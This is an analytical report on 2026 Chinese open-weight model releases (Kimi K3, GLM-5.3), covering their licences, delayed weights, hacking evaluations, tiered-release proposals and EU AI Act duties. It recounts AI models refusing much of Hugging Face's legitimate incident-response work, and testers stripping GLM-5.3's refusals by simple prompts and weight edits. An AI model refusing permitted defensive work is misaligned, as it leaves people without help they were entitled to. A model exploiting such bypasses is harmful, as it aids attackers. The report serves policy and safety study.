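In the summer of 2026, two Chinese developers published the weights of models that came close to the best American ones, each after briefly selling access only. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires most hosting companies to sign a contract with Moonshot. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model was better at hacking than the company had expected. The GLM-5.3 licence requires the very largest hosts to pass a security review.

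### Eleven days between service and download

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a countdown page on Hugging Face, had promised that date and gave no safety reason for the wait. The wait had commercial value because Moonshot was the only seller of the model, which was in such demand that the company had to pause new sign-ups, according to the technology blog Interconnected.

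Two outside bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, still managed to test K3 and released their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. With credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the strongest American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

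The testers could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. AISI planned to put K3 through the same tests as GLM-5.2 only after the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect Moonshot's decision to publish.

### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot AI lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune, share and sell K3 free of charge, subject to five clauses:

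1. Anyone who passes the model on must include the copyright and permission notices, and every user must obey the law.
2. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially, if the company and its affiliates earned more than $20 million in total over any 12 consecutive months.
3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display "Kimi K3" prominently.
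4. Clauses 2 and 3 do not apply to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners".
5. Moonshot gives no warranty and accepts no liability for the model or its output.

The second clause matters most. Moonshot defines Model as a Service as letting third parties run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Selling API access is the usual case. The definition excludes products that use the model only for a specific feature, such as a travel site's booking assistant, and services that only relay requests to another host.

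The $20 million threshold applies to everything the group earns, so a cloud company that makes most of its money from data storage would need an agreement before selling any access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Internal use excludes any use that makes the model's outputs available to third parties. On a literal reading, a large cloud company could let its programmers experiment with K3 but would need an agreement before using it to write product descriptions for its online shop.

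Unlike Meta's licence for Llama 4, the K3 licence has no list of banned uses. It also does not require hosts to monitor customers or block dangerous requests, though Moonshot could add such duties in the separate agreements. The published terms protect Moonshot's revenue and name recognition more than they prevent misuse.

### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot had asked for much less a year earlier. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the standard MIT licence plus a duty to display "Kimi K2" that applies above the same thresholds as K3's third clause. Hosts of any size could sell access to K2 without contacting Moonshot.

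Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls its licence "modified MIT" and credits the company with describing K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. In the G7's terms, K3 would be "Weights Available AI" because its licence restricts use.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, observe that many Chinese developers adopted the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence in 2025, after DeepSeek did so with R1. In 2026 the strongest Chinese developers adopted more restrictive licences, while Google and Meta moved to Apache 2.0. The licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, requires an agreement above a revenue threshold and prohibits certain uses.

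| Model | Weights published | Who has extra duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Makers of products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | The same, plus hosting companies with group revenue over $20 million in 12 months | Display the name; hosts must sign an agreement |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Nobody | Nothing beyond the MIT licence |
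| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Hosting companies with group revenue over $10 billion in 12 months | Pass Z.ai's security review |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Nobody | Nothing beyond the MIT licence |

### Whom a developer can hold to a licence

Companies that sell access to K3 are easy to find because they have to advertise. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot could compare such a list with the companies that had signed an agreement. If a host had not signed, Moonshot would know whom to sue, and the host would have assets and customers to lose. Moonshot could also refuse to certify that host as a partner for the next model. The display clause is also easy to check, because anyone can open a product with 100 million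 users and look for the name.

The licence is much harder to enforce against someone who runs K3 on a private machine. Moonshot may not know who they are, cannot see what they do with the model, and might have to sue in a country whose courts offer it little help. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, acknowledges that developers cannot observe or trace how people use published weights. A ban on misuse would therefore restrain mainly people who meant to respect it, as Meta's research licence did after the LLaMA leak.

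Moonshot's licence exempts internal use from the hosting and display clauses, so private users have few obligations beyond obeying the law.

A signed contract also binds a host whether or not copyright protects the weights. A public licence gives permission to copy something the licensor owns, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all. White and colleagues, for example, regard them as data. If a court agreed, Moonshot might struggle to enforce its public terms against someone who had never accepted them.

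Hosts can impose further terms on their customers. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids customers from using a model or its output to build a competing model. The public K3 licence contains no such ban. A Databricks customer therefore has fewer rights than someone who downloads K3, even if both use the same weights.

### Contracts and American sanctions

A host's agreement with Moonshot is also a transaction that the American government could prohibit. Under the old licence, an American company could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Peter Harrell, a specialist in export and transaction controls who served in the Biden administration, has argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban this. They might treat a download as a transfer of "information", which is exempt from some controls, rather than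 as a service or other transaction.

Interconnected argues that the new licence weakens that defence. The Commerce Department can block certain technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and a contract to share revenue is plainly a transaction. The government could also put Moonshot on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to do business with the company. Washington was already debating how to restrict Chinese open-weight models when Moonshot published K3.

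The licence could extend the effect of such a ban. If the government forbade a large American host to sign an agreement with Moonshot, the host would no longer meet Moonshot's condition for selling K3. But the ban would fall well short of removing the model from use. Hosts below the revenue threshold need no agreement, companies could go on using K3 internally, and hosts elsewhere could keep serving it unless they feared American penalties.

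### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights about two weeks later. The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. However, Z.ai had not planned for the model to improve so much at exploiting the flaws it found, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

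The scores in the following table come from Z.ai:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: confirming known flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved out of 869, with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
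| ExploitGym: the same tasks, with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 led narrowly at finding flaws but was well behind the closed models at exploiting them. Z.ai's ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those UK AISI and CAISI had published in July, which makes its figures on that test more credible.

The ExploitGym comparison is less straightforward. Z.ai adjusted each model's running time using a typical speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, rather than using clock time. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, interprets this as giving the models equal numbers of tokens. But if Z.ai divided the tokens a model produced by its typical speed, two hours would allow GLM-5.3 about 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, which would favour Z.ai's model. The analysis also notes that Z.ai does not list Fable 5 and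 Sol among the models it ran on this test, so their scores must come from elsewhere.

OpenAI had justified publishing gpt-oss partly by showing that it was hardly more dangerous than the open-weight models already available. Z.ai could not have made that argument about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, because by Z.ai's own figures the model solved almost three times as many exploitation tasks as Kimi K3 within the two-hour limit.

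### What happened between launch and publication

Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios. Other customers could use the model through Z.ai's API and its coding subscriptions, which started at $18 a month. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Z.ai said it would add more partners over time. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a copy of the application form, invites organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply.

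The restriction resembles the trusted-access programmes of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could be effective only until Z.ai published the weights.

Z.ai also worked with Chinese security teams to search real software for vulnerabilities using its models. After expert review, the total was 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3*. Z.ai set up a public ledger to track them and offered to scan code for open-source maintainers who asked. It presented the release as a benefit to defenders, who it said needed an "open shield" against attacks.

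Z.ai said it spent the two weeks on safety evaluations and "hardening", or making safeguards harder to bypass, according to IlSoftware.it (2026). The model card gives detailed methods for the capability tests but does not describe what the hardening changed or what the partners found. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from KIberblick, a German guide to AI for IT professionals, concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

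KIberblick dates the publication of the weights to 28 August and noze to 25 August. Either way, Z.ai met its announced schedule or finished slightly early.

### The security review in the GLM-5.3 licence

The licence that came with the weights is close to the MIT licence except for one clause. If a hosting company and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months, the company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before any commercial use of the model. Brand and Lambert quote the clause in full, and noze and KIberblick describe it in the same way. Z.ai sets the review's scope and method, which must be reasonable. The definition of a hosting business has the same two exclusions as Moonshot's.

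Z.ai's threshold is 500 times higher than Moonshot's, so it affects only very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Reviewing them could make sense because they could offer the model to so many customers. But they also have some of the best security teams in the industry, while smaller hosts, which may supervise customers less closely, can serve GLM-5.3 without any review. A criminal could use one of those hosts or run the model privately. Z.ai does not specify the purpose of the review, and it could also use the clause to decide which of its largest competitors may sell its model.

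An American cloud company might be reluctant to let a Chinese developer examine its security. Brand and Lambert see another obstacle in the licence's failure to define "affiliates", although the Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law. They think such uncertainty discourages adoption when companies have many other models to choose from.

Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 321 billion weights, under the ordinary MIT licence, so any host can sell it without a review. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model.

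### What two weeks could show

Baptista and Chen quote a specialist who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying weights. The delay meets the basic definition of a staged release, since Z.ai first offered limited access to the model and ran checks before going further. Meeting that definition does not establish how much the checks could have revealed.

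In two weeks, security experts can run standard tests, look for ways round the refusals and report the worst problems. A thorough outside assessment can take longer. CAISI (2026), working with the published weights, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The GLM-5.3 model card reports no adversarial fine-tuning like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, which tests for a kind of misuse that begins only when the weights are public.

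Two weeks was also too short to fix the vulnerabilities. When Z.ai launched the model, it had publicly disclosed 53 of the 2,436, about 2%, and was still notifying the affected projects about the others. Publishing the weights gave anyone who downloaded them a tool that might find the same flaws before the maintainers had fixed them. Anthropic's partners, who had had months, found in the spring that checking and patching vulnerabilities took longer than discovering them.

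No outsider is known to have had the power to stop the release. Z.ai chose the partners and set the date before the tests were complete. It might have postponed the release if a partner had found something alarming, but it did not say publicly what finding would have made it wait longer. The partners' findings on GLM-5.3 stayed private. By contrast, the public could read an independent assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out, although Moonshot had claimed no safety purpose for its eleven-day delay.

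### Independent tests after the release

NIST, the American government's standards institute, which includes CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity to date and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The two-week delay added little to that gap, so it gave defenders only slightly more time to prepare.

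Anthropic published its own tests in September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that, on the Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. The success rates, 12% and 14%, are much lower than Z.ai's score of 54.4% because Anthropic counted only complete attacks, while Z.ai gave credit for each stage the model reached.

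Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model combined several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine so that a malicious web page could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller Flash model took eight hours to build an attack from two public flaws, one of them recently disclosed. The work required 20 minutes of human attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Patches for known flaws protect only people who have installed them, and cheap attacks like this leave less time to do so.

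Anthropic sells a competing model and favours restricting access to this kind of ability, so it has an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 is dangerous. But Irregular, a security research firm, also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had tested. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in separate tests that were not identical. Irregular's results also give a reason to doubt some of the scores for finding flaws, because GLM-5.3 may have remembered some flaws from its training instead of discovering them. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined in one test.

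The safeguards did little in either set of tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and Anthropic bypassed its refusals with fairly simple techniques. Anthropic also weakened the refusals by altering the weights, and the model kept most of its other abilities. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help with attacks.

The cost of hardware keeps some people from running GLM-5.3 privately. KIberblick lists a compressed version of 467 gigabytes that would just fit on a computer costing a little over €10,000, and a smaller one of 217 gigabytes that works noticeably less well. KIberblick argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford such a machine could already have paid for a commercial model. Those buyers did already have access to a model, but a commercial provider can block a customer it catches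 planning an attack.

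## Two proposals for release in tiers

Z.ai decided on its own how long to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 and what to check in the meantime. Two groups have proposed general rules for such decisions. Under both, the more dangerous a model is, the fewer people can download it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote *Beyond the Binary* for CFG, the Brussels think tank. Tse and colleagues wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

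### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

When Özcan and colleagues finished their report in July 2025, developers had no common standard for deciding which weights to publish. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated that May, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. Özcan and colleagues concluded that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. The comparison is limited evidence for this, because a high general score does not show that a model is dangerous in biology. They acknowledge that the index does not match Anthropic's own risk tests, which Anthropic had not disclosed.

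They neither number nor name their tiers, but they describe four levels of access:

| Level | What people get | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model | Most models |
| Verified download | Credentialed researchers can download it if they meet security standards | Frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have a clear scientific benefit |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers can experiment with the model but do not receive the weights | Models that still have research value but are too risky to hand out widely |
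| No release | Nobody outside the developer has access | Models that no form of access makes safe enough |

A risk assessment determines the level. Evaluators test what the model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as helping someone attack a power grid. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the developer then present a "safety case", a set of precise claims about the model's safety with the evidence and reasoning behind each. The developer bears the burden of proof and should open a model only with credible evidence that people can manage its risks.

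Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, government bodies such as the UK's AISI, to develop the thresholds and test methods, and they set no thresholds themselves. Developers would apply the thresholds and tests before a release, and governments would enforce them. Özcan and colleagues do not say who would make the final decision if a developer and an institute disagreed about a model.

The verified downloads are modeled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to sensitive health data. Meta released LLaMA in a similar way, and one leak made the weights public. A sandbox avoids this problem because nobody receives the weights, but researchers can run only the experiments that the operator supports.

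### What developers, evaluators and governments would do

Developers would prepare a staged-release plan, pay to run the restricted channels, and invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, including encryption that lets only people with a key modify the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers who care about openness could help people adopt existing models instead of always publishing more powerful ones. They have little confidence in licence conditions, citing reports that Chinese researchers used Llama for military work despite Meta's ban.

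Evaluators would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, which is difficult even within one field. Özcan and colleagues compare two American reports on biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised design tools and found that they could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation tested general language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert performance in biology. Both concluded that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise, but their reports differed greatly in urgency. A model's tier could therefore depend on which experts an institute consulted. Özcan and colleagues recommend giving the institutes permanent scientific panels, like the one that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or pairing the institutes with security agencies that hold classified information.

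Governments would run joint drills with other countries, tighten controls on laboratory equipment and the ingredients of weapons, and set up teams to track the misuse of AI. These measures would help even if a developer ignored the tiers and released a dangerous model.

Özcan and colleagues also argue that publishing training data and code along with the weights can make misuse easier, because it helps people retrain the model. Supporters of fully open-source AI may object to this part of the proposal. The Open Source Initiative and Stanford HAI want developers to publish more of this material so that outsiders can study it. Özcan and colleagues offer no measurement of the added risk, and they ask funders to support research into which parts of a release contribute most to it.

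### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues take their zones from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which assessed models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and self-replication. It used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. Tse and colleagues adapt this method to open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, so most open-weight models fall outside their rules.

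| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and collect reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, approve users individually, or offer the model through an API while deciding about the weights |
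| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, hosting companies, security teams and governments have to limit the damage.

Assessors place a model by considering four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and what rules and supervision apply there. Published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unsupervised private project.
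- **Threat source:** who or what might cause harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with ready-made tricks, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
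- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example by patching software quickly or checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The environment, the threats and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses a threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. This comparison resembles an inequality, but the quantities have no units. Tse and colleagues ask assessors to make a "holistic judgment" of all four dimensions instead of testing each separately.

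### Why open weights get lower thresholds

Tse and colleagues assess a closed model together with its host's filters, monitoring and bans. Published weights lack these protections and reach every kind of attacker at once, including ordinary users who download copies that others have modified to stop refusing requests. An open model can therefore belong in the yellow zone while a closed model with the same hacking skill belongs in the green.

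Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is less sharp in practice, because customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API can sometimes override its safeguards. They also expect that thresholds for open models could rise as outside experts find and repair more faults.

Assessors could easily count the same danger twice. If they test an open model after removing its refusals, its score already includes the effect of losing that safeguard, and lowering the threshold because people can remove refusals would count that effect again. The lower threshold is easier to justify by the loss of other protections that a host provides, such as monitoring and bans.

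### More scrutiny near the frontier

The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed ones:

| Open-weight model's ability | Recommended scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Well below the closed frontier | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community |
| About level with it | Standard evaluation protocols and shared safety guidance |
| Above it | The most intensive tests before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |

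This proposal turns marginal risk into a schedule of tests. But comparing a model with the frontier can reduce the scrutiny it receives even when it is no less dangerous. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, every open-weight model fell further behind the frontier without becoming any safer. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by setting red lines that do not depend on the frontier and by asking developers to review regularly whether small increases in risk have added up.

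They also do not say whether the frontier includes models that only approved customers can use. Most attackers could not get access to Mythos Preview, so an open model that equalled it would give them far more new capability than a comparison with the frontier suggests.

### GLM-5.3 as a test case

Tse and colleagues do not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone, but outsiders can try their method on the published evidence. How the model compares with the frontier depends on the skill. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 1,769 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work run by Artificial Analysis, against 1,743 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,730 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 was also about level with them at finding software flaws, but within two hours it solved only about half as many exploitation tasks as Sol. An assessor who gives most weight to finding flaws would ask for the scrutiny due to a frontier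 model, while one concerned mainly with working attacks could argue for less.

The four dimensions also leave room for disagreement:

| Dimension | Reasons for caution | Reasons for less concern |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone may run the model, and only the very largest hosts need a security review | Few people can afford the hardware to run it well in private |
| Threat source | Anthropic bypassed the refusals easily and also weakened them by altering the weights | Fine-tuning such a large model takes money and skill |
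| Enabling capability | With Anthropic's researchers, it combined several browser flaws into an attack that could read a visitor's files | It completed only 12% of attempted attacks on known Chrome flaws |
| Societal resilience | Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws it had found when it launched the model | Defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws |

Anthropic's results came after Z.ai had published the weights. When Z.ai made the decision, it had its own tests and its partners' private findings.

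Green is hard to justify on this evidence. A green model must remain acceptably safe after hostile modification, and Tse and colleagues call testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Z.ai's model card reports no such test. The card also has no results on biology, so outsiders cannot use it to classify the model on biological threats, which are one of the areas with red lines.

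Choosing between yellow and red takes more judgement. An assessor might consider any reliable help with browser attacks intolerable, or might tolerate a 12% success rate while defenders have the same tool. Tse and colleagues give no numerical threshold for release.

Z.ai released the model in stages, which fits yellow. But publishing the weights ended the restrictions that make a yellow model's risk tolerable. To justify that last step, Z.ai would have to show that the risk had fallen to green during the two weeks, or that the model had been green all along. It could have done this by publishing what its partners found, what the "hardening" changed and how well the changes survived fine-tuning. Without this information, outsiders can see that Z.ai followed the steps for a yellow model but not whether it was right to publish the weights.

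### Z.ai as author and subject

Three of the framework's eight named contributors work for Z.ai, which had already released GLM-5.3 when they helped write the rules. The framework presents that release as a practical example of choosing a suitable form of access. It states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it cites Z.ai's own announcement of 14 August, when the evaluations had about two weeks left to run. The announcement could therefore show only what Z.ai planned.

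Concordia AI also had a connection to the framework. Tse and colleagues thank Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI for his comments on it. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* identifies Wagner as the specialist who told Reuters that Z.ai's delay was probably a first for a Chinese developer.

The rules are nevertheless stricter than Z.ai's published practice. They include tests that Z.ai's model card does not report, and a company that wanted only to defend its release would probably not have endorsed them. Tse and colleagues also took comments from outsiders, including Stephen Casper, whose research shows how easily people can undo safeguards. Z.ai could make the framework more credible by using it to assess its next model and publishing the full assessment, with the reasons for the zone it chose.

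### Does precaution penalise open developers?

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the release of GLM-5.3 lent credibility to both sides of the debate over open weights. A year earlier, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, had made a case against tiers. It argues that cautious rules burden open developers most, even if the rules apply to everyone. A closed developer can satisfy a licensing or liability rule by monitoring its customers and blocking some of them, but an open developer has no such control, so its only safe choice may be not to publish.

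A supporter of tiers can reply that the rules treat open and closed release differently because only a closed developer can correct a mistake for every user after release. This justifies some difference between the thresholds but does not show how large it should be. Without numerical thresholds, a developer could spend heavily on training a model and learn only afterwards that it is not allowed to publish the weights.

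The two sides differ most over what to do when the evidence is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues would keep a model closed until its developer shows that release is safe enough. AI Frontiers would permit release unless there is solid evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. In August 2025 it could argue that even the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. The 2026 tests make that claim much harder to defend for hacking, but they did not cover biology or propaganda.

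They are closer on what should happen before release. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and document their reasons for releasing a model. It would therefore accept audited release, as long as the audit informs the decision and an uncertain result does not automatically block publication.

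### Defences outside the model

The commentary also argues that people expect too much of safeguards in the model. Causing harm usually takes several steps, and other organisations can interrupt them. Banks can block a fraudulent payment, software companies can repair a flaw, and suppliers can refuse to sell materials for a weapon. These defences work whichever model a criminal uses, including a stolen one or one stripped of its refusals.

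Both proposals already allow for this. Özcan and colleagues devote a large part of theirs to preparing society, and Tse and colleagues allow a more permissive threshold when society is more resilient. But defences vary from place to place. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights are available in every country. A large bank may patch a flaw within hours of learning about it, while a small hospital takes months. Assessors would have to decide whose defences to count, and a threshold that suits the bank could leave the hospital exposed.

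### Would tiers protect the incumbents?

Keeping the best models closed would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, which the commentary calls "digital feudalism". The commentary cites the 140,000 modified versions of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen that developers had shared by August 2025. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that this concentration of power could let the leading companies shape the rules and keep out competitors.

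Light scrutiny for models well below the frontier would spare most small developers. But the framework's heaviest demands fall on open developers who overtake the closed ones, when they could threaten the incumbents most. The verified downloads in *Beyond the Binary* would do little for a start-up that wants to build a product, since they are for credentialed researchers. An open developer would be at less of a disadvantage if closed models of equal ability also faced outside audits, which neither proposal guarantees.

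Brookings uses the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 to show what defenders could lose. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. It then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2. Trusted-access programmes now reduce refusals for approved defenders, but a company under attack may not be able to wait days for approval. The case is good evidence for keeping capable open models available, but weaker evidence against delaying a more powerful one, because GLM-5.2 was already public and neither proposal would routinely withdraw existing models.

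### If one developer ignores the tiers

Other critics could object that the tiers are too weak. Both proposals rely on developers to follow them, and neither includes a penalty for those that don't. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that existing safety efforts are voluntary and differ from company to company. Z.ai is the only developer that helped write the framework, which does not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Meta.

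A single developer's decision to release a dangerous model can undo the restraint of the others. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten developers, it falls to about 35%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why restraint becomes less effective as more companies reach the frontier. The developers who held back would also lose customers to the one who did not.

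Tse and colleagues would rely on the platforms where people find and run models. Sites such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope could check who downloads a risky model, and hosting companies could monitor its use. These controls would cover many users of models whose developers had ignored the tiers, but not anyone who got the weights through a torrent, as happened with LLaMA. Platforms would also need a reason to refuse to host popular models.

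Özcan and colleagues want enforceable standards and cooperation between safety institutes in different countries, because a rule in one country does not stop its residents from downloading weights published in another.

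## The EU AI Act and the American audit laws

The release tiers proposed by CFG and by Z.ai and Concordia AI are not legally binding. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and in 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on auditing AI developers. None of these laws requires a developer to get a government's approval before publishing weights. The EU requires documents, tests and incident reports, and Illinois will require a yearly audit.

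### Duties of every provider in the EU

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Most duties fall on the model's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, for money or free of charge. A Chinese or American company that posts weights on Hugging Face for Europeans to download is therefore a provider.

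The EU AI Act requires providers to document their models for regulators and for the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Act exempts some open-source providers from some of these duties, and adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

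| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model that qualifies as open source | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
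| Evaluation, including adversarial tests | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model and its hardware from cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

EU legislators exempted open-source providers from the documentation requirement because people can learn much of what the documentation would contain by examining the published model. People cannot tell from the weights what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so the duties on training data and copyright remain. The training-data summary follows a template that the Commission published on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Providers name their main datasets and the largest websites they copied from, which is less than the Open Source Initiative (OSI) asks for.

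### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced ones despite the computing used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because very many businesses use it.

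A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program calculates the correction.

Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported training the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3.1 Pro is probably over the threshold. Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, would need about 56 trillion tokens. The Act also counts fine-tuning and any computing used to generate training data, so either model could cross the threshold after fewer tokens.

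A model with systemic risk loses the open-source exemption entirely. The exemption therefore helps publishers of small and medium-sized models but does little for developers of the most capable open-weight models.

### Which licences count as open source

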